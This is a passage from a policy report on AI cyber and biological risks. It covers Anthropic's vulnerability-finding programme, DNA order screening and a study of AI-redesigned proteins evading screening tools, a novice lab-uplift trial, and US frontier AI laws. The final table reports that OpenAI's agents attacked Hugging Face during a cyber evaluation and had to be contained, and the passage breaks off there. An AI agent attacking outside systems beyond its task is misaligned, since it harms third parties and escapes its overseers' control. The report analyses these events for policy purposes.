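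Neither figure is conclusive. The count would miss a flaw that a partner fixed in its own product without crediting Anthropic. Low exploitation could mean either that nobody wanted to exploit the flaws or that someone fixed them in time.

Garrity's claims about severity are better supported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for a volunteer with 40 reports to know which to read first.

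Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is another example. By early November, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had ruled on 25 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Anthropic's outside firms, by contrast, have confirmed 94% of findings. One project can't show how accurate the findings are overall, and the two figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. When a maintainer says a report is not worth acting on, the disagreement with the firms may therefore be more about whether the flaw matters than about what the code does.

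Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It reports, from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November. But the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, which makes a near halt in patching unlikely. Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two records, and that is a fair complaint. VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. But a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting many flaws more than once.

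In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses the objection by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone check later that the company has not altered its account. Until the details are public, however, the fingerprint can't show whether the flaw is important.

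Some evidence from outside the programme suggests that flaws have become easier to find. Epoch AI found a spike in the number of flaws that 21 major organisations had disclosed. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, but that there may be other causes.

### What governments have added

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary federal review, which gives officials access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. Officials would use a classified test to decide which models qualify. In late July the framework for this access was still under development, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

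Early federal access leaves other defenders less time to prepare. A power company, for example, loses a month if it has to wait 30 days while officials study a model. The wait is worthwhile only if the government uses the time to find dangers or protect systems that the partners would have missed.

The second part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War run it with companies that choose to take part. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same code, confirm which flaws are real and decide which need fixing first. The order allowed 30 days to set it up, and the White House announced it 42 days after the order, on 14 July. In the announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity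 Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising flaws.

In August, CISA launched Gold Eagle, which was more modest. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes it as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates before passing them to the agency's existing disclosure system. This is useful, given how many duplicates Anthropic found in its own list. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. It also doesn't supply anyone to write the patches.

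Most outside experts made some version of this objection. Luta Security, which specialises in handling reports of flaws, says a clearinghouse without the internal processes to act on reports is like "an organism without a digestive system". ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) quotes an expert who wants the government to also fund repairs and support open-source maintainers. The experts cited in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could still help organisations decide what to patch first.

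Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. The main legal protections for firms that share cyber information with the government were due to expire on 30 September, eleven weeks after Gold Eagle's launch, unless Congress extended them. A voluntary scheme depends heavily on such protections, because a company that fears a lawsuit can stay out.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on 22 June. Such a statement can give defenders in all five countries the same advice, but it has no legal force, and its effect depends on what each government requires or pays for.

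### Who can use the help

Hospitals and small public agencies were largely absent from the first group of partners. Leaving them out was defensible at first, because fixing widely used software at its source protects more people than giving the model to one hospital. It becomes harder to defend once patches exist and users have to install them.

A case from October shows how little time defenders can have. Cisco had found a flaw in its email security product through its own scanning, and attackers were already exploiting it. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it and three other flaws. Nothing suggests that AI played a part in these attacks. A town council or private hospital running the same product faces the same attackers, but it isn't bound by the federal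 deadline and probably lacks the staff to meet it. A hospital must also test an update before installing it and find a safe time to restart the machines.

Since August, Anthropic has been building Mythos 5 into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Users receive suggested patches or alerts but can't instruct the model directly, which reduces the risk of misuse and the skill required. Hospitals and municipal services can also apply for the first level of the October programme, according to Pplware's *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas*. These changes widen access, but they do little for organisations that have nobody to act on the alerts.

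Anthropic's funding has the same limitation because most of it is in credits for using the model. In addition to the $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, also in credits. Credits may help to automate some repairs, but they don't pay maintainers' wages, and Anthropic itself identifies human capacity as the bottleneck. Giving a larger share in cash would address the shortage more directly.

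Some protection doesn't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intrusion. These measures are old, but they work against flaws nobody has found yet, and for a small agency they may be a better first purchase than an AI scanner.

### Should a company choose the defenders?

In April, the main argument for letting Anthropic choose the partners was speed. Anthropic had the model and knew what it could do, and no public body was ready to make the selection. Glasswing had been running for more than three months by the time Gold Eagle opened. Many of the launch partners were also obvious choices for protecting the most computers quickly.

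Early access is commercially valuable, and two of the partners, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. A company inside the programme can repair its products before a competitor outside knows about the flaws. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a critical blog post, argues that partners can also influence when flaws in their own products become public. The post presents this as part of a wider privatisation, since the US standards agency NIST was reducing its work on the public database of flaws in the same month.

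Anthropic appears to accept part of this criticism. Its launch statement suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects, and it now vets applicants for the least restricted level together with the US government. Joint vetting means that a private company no longer decides alone, but it also gives Washington more power over defenders abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that after the government's June order took Mythos 5 offline, the company restored it to a set of US organisations with official approval. A European power company that had planned its defences around the model would have had good reason to worry. Published criteria and a right to appeal would help applicants everywhere, whoever makes the decision.

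### Did the fixes arrive first?

Anthropic estimated that others could match Mythos Preview in October 2026 at the earliest. Open-weight models usually lag by six to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. It may well take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models.

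The fixes are far from complete on either schedule. In early November, nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, and most of its candidate flaws had not had an outside review. Attackers don't need a model equal to Mythos Preview to find some of the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found and fixed one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Defenders made these discoveries, but a criminal with similar tools would not have told the maintainers.

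The months of restriction were still useful. Anthropic puts the most serious flaws first, and fixing one flaw in a major operating system may matter more than fixing hundreds in obscure programs. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD and video flaws before Anthropic described them in April, and Firefox users have had Mozilla's fixes since the spring. Partners with their own engineers used the time well.

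A longer restriction would do much less for the open-source backlog. Defenders started early but need years to finish, so another month of restriction would remove only a small part of the exposure. Another hundred paid maintainers could remove far more. Anthropic also holds a growing list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, and anyone who stole the list would not need a model like Mythos Preview to find those flaws.

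## Screening DNA orders and preparing for biological attacks

Anyone can copy a software patch for free, but every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected, so it is more important to stop a biological attack early than a cyberattack. Companies that turn genetic designs into physical DNA are a good place to do this. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from them online, and they can check each order before filling it. The check works the same way whether the customer had help from an American AI model, a Chinese one or a textbook. Koonin uses this screening as his template for narrow international agreements.

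### How suppliers screen orders

Screening of DNA orders long predates chatbots. Researchers chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and companies had software for checking orders by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

A DNA supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Software compares the requested DNA with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The supplier also keeps records of orders, which can help investigators later or reveal a pattern across orders that look harmless on their own.

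Gammack, who heads a company that screens DNA orders, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue that a less careful competitor may take. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) write in *Competitive Compliance* that free open-source tools have reduced the cost. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows.

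Screening tools also disagree about some sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that when they did, usually only one tool differed from the rest, partly because developers define "sequence of concern" differently. One supplier might therefore fill an order that another would refuse.

### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Comparing orders with a database works best when a threat resembles something already in it. AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. To test whether this could defeat screening, a team led by Microsoft researchers used open-source software to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein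 design tools*). The team worked with four synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the study.

WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. Existing screening tools caught them inconsistently and missed thousands. The researchers and the tools' developers then updated the software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. That figure appears to refer to the variants most likely to keep their original function, so the 3% missed is not 3% of all 75,000.

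The variants existed only as computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the ones the software missed would work as proteins. The study is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the software than of danger to the public. It also supports controlling the physical step of making DNA, because the design tools were open source and no AI company could have withdrawn them.

The update was a quick success for defence. The developers of a few screening tools can protect many suppliers at once, whereas a fix for Windows has to reach every hospital separately. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that the software screens for known proteins, and that predicting which newly invented ones could be dangerous will be much harder. Just over a year after the study, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents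 may already have made many screening methods inadequate without further updates. All three work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, and Alexanian also helped to write the Microsoft-led study.

AI developers can make screening easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use such a mark to recognise designs from participating tools. But anyone who wanted to avoid the mark could use a different tool, so a missing mark doesn't show that an order is safe.

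### What novices managed with AI help

Someone who obtains the DNA still has to do difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots helped with it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet without chatbots, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

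Four people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. These results suggest a modest benefit, though an effect at the upper end of the interval would be worrying. Participants with AI thought it less helpful by the end of the trial than near the start, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

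One obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could give better advice, even if novices still lacked the manual skill.

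The trial cannot show how much 2026 models would help a novice. It is also a poor guide to how much any model would help a trained biologist or an organised group, since it included neither. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes that AI now beats virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. This doesn't establish a larger practical benefit, because models already did well on biology tests in 2025 and the advantage largely disappeared in laboratory work. Only another trial could settle the question. Because open-weight models lag behind the most advanced ones, the 2025 result is probably a better guide to the models people can now download than to the best ones companies sell.

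The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, and screening is meant to make the materials harder to get.

### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening DNA orders, fifteen months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the details in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

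Anyone who receives US federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using a tool verified by the standards agency NIST. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous framework, from 2024, asked suppliers to check stretches of 200 nucleotides until October 2026, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

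An institution can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher broke the rules. NIST will also test suppliers with realistic challenges instead of relying on their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. Many careful suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a shared screening protocol, but Gammack describes the arrangement as largely an honour system. A non-member that sells only to private customers has no federal duty to screen them. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but nothing enforces this.

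Benchtop synthesisers are another difficulty because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The new policy requires grantees to buy machines that run only jobs authorised by a verified screening tool. This improves on the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of the machines. But the new policy leaves out machines already in laboratories, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

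Other experts quoted in the article support the policy but worry about its limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks someone could evade the length threshold by using shorter pieces. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Since this is executive policy, a later president could also revise it.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would direct the commerce secretary to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former White House officials in calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping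 (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Major American DNA suppliers also support the requirement, even though it would fall on them and not on the AI companies.

Britain has no equivalent duty. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers everyone who buys or supplies synthetic DNA in the country, but following it is voluntary. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories to check customers and report warning signs.

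RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* found that screening practices were uneven and compared three ways to improve them: voluntary guidance, screening conditions on EU research funding and purchasing, and mandatory regulation. The second option would resemble the new American policy and share its main weakness, since it would leave out buyers who don't need public money.

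Each government has limited control over screening, because a customer refused in one country may be able to order from another. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The United States has some influence abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening without a treaty. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the US–China AI talks, since it puts little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. An agreement on screening seems much easier to ask for than a limit on training.

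Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This protects people only if attackers can't tell which suppliers don't do both, so Monrad and colleagues want governments and companies to keep that somewhat uncertain. Reporting suspicious orders also helps, because an attacker who tries several suppliers is likely to reach one that alerts the police.

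### If a pathogen gets through

Synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall points out that people can modify existing DNA instead of building it from scratch, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other sources of risk, such as live pathogens and contract laboratories. Screening alone would also give no protection against a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident. Other defences limit the harm after a release, and they differ mainly in whether they require identifying the pathogen first.

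| Defence | Does it depend on knowing the pathogen? | When the work must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, such as testing sewage and hospital samples | Only if the tests look for a fixed list | Continuously, before any outbreak |
| Cleaner indoor air, through ventilation and filters | No, but it helps only against airborne spread | Building by building, over years |
| Stockpiles | No for protective masks; yes for most drugs and vaccines | Before an outbreak, with regular replacement |
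| New vaccines | Yes | Mostly afterwards; the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months |

In a hypothetical outbreak where infections double every week and nothing slows them, they grow more than 16,000-fold in a hundred days. Even a vaccine developed in a hundred days, a target that several governments have adopted, would arrive after enormous damage. If surveillance started the response two weeks earlier, there would be a quarter as many infections when it began. But surveillance saves nobody by itself, so health officials also need masks, hospital beds and the authority to act on a warning.

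Cleaner air and good masks work even against an engineered pathogen that nobody has seen before. But somebody has to pay for them in thousands of buildings, with no attack in sight. They would also reduce ordinary respiratory disease, so governments don't need to believe in AI-assisted bioterrorism to find them worthwhile. Wang reports that Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness for much the same reason. The British estimate of £3.50 per pound covers only screening, so it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between these measures and more screening.

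Tracing a biological attack to its source is another defence, since a state that expects exposure has more reason to hold back. It would do little to deter someone who doesn't mind being caught. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, warns in *Seeking the Source* that AI could design agents that existing methods can't trace, but it also thinks AI could improve those methods.

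### Why biology strengthens the case for safeguards on models

ChinaTalk points out that defenses against biological attacks can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one capable attacker finds a gap. Suppose screening and the other barriers stop 99.9% of serious attempts. If there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If safeguards on AI models deter half of the attackers, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are made up, but they show why reducing the number of capable attackers is worthwhile even when later barriers are very good.

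How much resilience can help after a biological attack depends on the pathogen. A toxin or a disease that doesn't spread between people causes limited damage, and a well-prepared hospital can save many of those exposed. With a highly contagious pathogen, each infected person can infect others, and the best remedy may not arrive for months. Among the ways people could misuse AI, releasing such a pathogen is probably the one where adaptation helps least once the harm has begun.

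The novice trial is the best reason for caution about this argument. If only about 6% of people can complete the core tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, information was not their only obstacle, and removing it from a chatbot may achieve less than advocates hope. But a company deciding whether to keep its safeguards must consider its next model as well as those from 2025, and it can't take back an open-weight release if the next trial shows a large benefit to novices. The trial is also too imprecise to justify reversing several companies' 2025 decision to add safeguards.

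Timing is another reason to keep model safeguards. The American policy needs about eleven months to take full effect. If a new biological capability appeared in a restricted model today and reached open-weight models seven months later, people would be exposed for about four months before the policy was fully in force. If the company released the model without safeguards today, they would be exposed for all eleven. The seven-month lag comes from cyber tests and may not hold for biology. These figures also understate the exposure, because the policy won't cover private buyers even when it is fully in force. Safeguards are therefore most useful if Congress uses the delay to extend screening to all buyers.

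AI companies' safeguards against biological misuse should be narrow. Companies can refuse the most dangerous kinds of help while giving vetted researchers wider access, as they now do for security work. These safeguards are most useful in general-purpose assistants that could guide an inexperienced person through a long project. They cannot restrict open-source protein design tools like those Wittmann and colleagues used, for which the supplier's check on the DNA order remains the better control.

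## US transparency laws for frontier developers

American AI companies mostly choose their own safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. In 2024 California nearly made adequate safeguards a condition of releasing a model. A year later it settled for a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York, Illinois and Congress have since built on that approach.

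### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence, and the attorney general could have sued those who judged it badly.

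Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and very light-touch. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The table compares SB 1047 with the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

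| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Written before training, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance | A published framework on ten topics, which the developer must follow |
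| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes a report |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
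| Power to stop a model | A court order; the developer must also be able to shut down its own copies | None |

For open-weight models, the most important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is SB 1047's release rule, the only provision that could have stopped an American company from publishing dangerous weights. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to weights that others had already downloaded. SB 53 allows the company to publish dangerous weights if it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments.

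SB 1047 would also have had some effect on foreign developers. Operators of very large computing clusters, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips, would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. SB 53 has no such rule, so California may have less information about foreign laboratories that rent American computers than it would have had under the vetoed bill.

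For serious violations, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been at least ten times SB 53's. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation that harmed someone or threatened public safety would have been at least $10 million, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Its penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

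SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. It must then do what it described. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it punishes a protected whistleblower, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

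SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety plan. A company can publish a plan with a high threshold for danger and still comply with the law. It can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act shifted from restricting releases to requiring disclosure before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. The final law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

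Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits and had passed by the time the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An auditor can compare a company's published account with its internal records, which ordinary readers can't do. This improves on SB 53, but an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own plan will pass a company that follows a weak plan.

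Different deadlines need not cause much trouble, because a company that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours can send California a similar report the same day. In effect, the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, which is one reason the industry wants Congress to replace the state laws.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

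An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the head of the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But it can still put pressure on states, and a state can retreat without losing in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC complains that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

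The industry's best argument for a national rule is that companies operating in fifty states need consistent definitions and duties. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the total depends heavily on its assumptions about adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and three laws that apply to a handful of very large developers can account for only a small part of it.

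California's SB 53 already partly addresses duplicate reporting by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Companies would then follow one procedure, and Congress would not need to override state law.

The White House has also sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its main advantage is that the companies could start hiring auditors without waiting for Congress.

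### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first proposed federal rules for frontier developers in a 269-page draft in June 2026. The draft would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Roll Call that this would make federal rules the maximum that states could require, rather than a minimum they could build on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

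The sponsors then split the draft into eleven bills. They put the safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. The bill would keep SB 53's basic approach but add stronger outside checks and a power to stop a model.

The duties grow with the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would publish a report at release and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor would check each year whether they followed the framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

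This last check covers what ordinary audits miss. The organisation would report at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The standard for passing a model is harder to defend. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but two honest assessors could easily disagree because the bill has no method for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic.

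The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The procedure has two stages:

1. A provisional order can take effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.
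2. A final order needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

A company could lose the use of a model for 135 days before the first renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders are a form of prevention, but development would continue by default, unlike under Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. An order would also cover modified copies, but in practice it would not reach those that people abroad had already downloaded.

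The procedure would improve on the government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. An official who acted because of imminent catastrophic risk would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order, and could not use any other legal power instead. But this restriction applies only to orders issued on those grounds, so an administration could still avoid the safeguards by using export controls for a different stated reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals.

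The bill has other weaknesses. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so more dangerous models could fall below it as algorithms improve. The ban on false statements would cover only statements in release reports that the developer knows are false, whereas SB 53 covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them.

The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date for this clause, which protects every AI developer, including those too small to have federal duties. A company just below the threshold of 10^26 operations could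 therefore escape both state and federal rules on catastrophic risk in these three areas.

### The bill after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

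The new plan answers Carson's objection but makes it hard to tell whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had died. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of a reportable incident would be weaker. A court might have to compare the laws provision by provision, and companies would not know the result in advance. That seems a smaller problem than preventing states from responding to new risks at all.

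The bill has not become law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to committees. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors must introduce it again.

A federal bill could still fail under a Democratic majority, because Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. National Law Review says Congress is now much less likely to override state laws, and it advises companies to keep working on compliance. For now, the states provide nearly all the binding disclosure rules for frontier developers.

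### What the law required after the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of these laws. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation |
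| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some of its training for two weeks |
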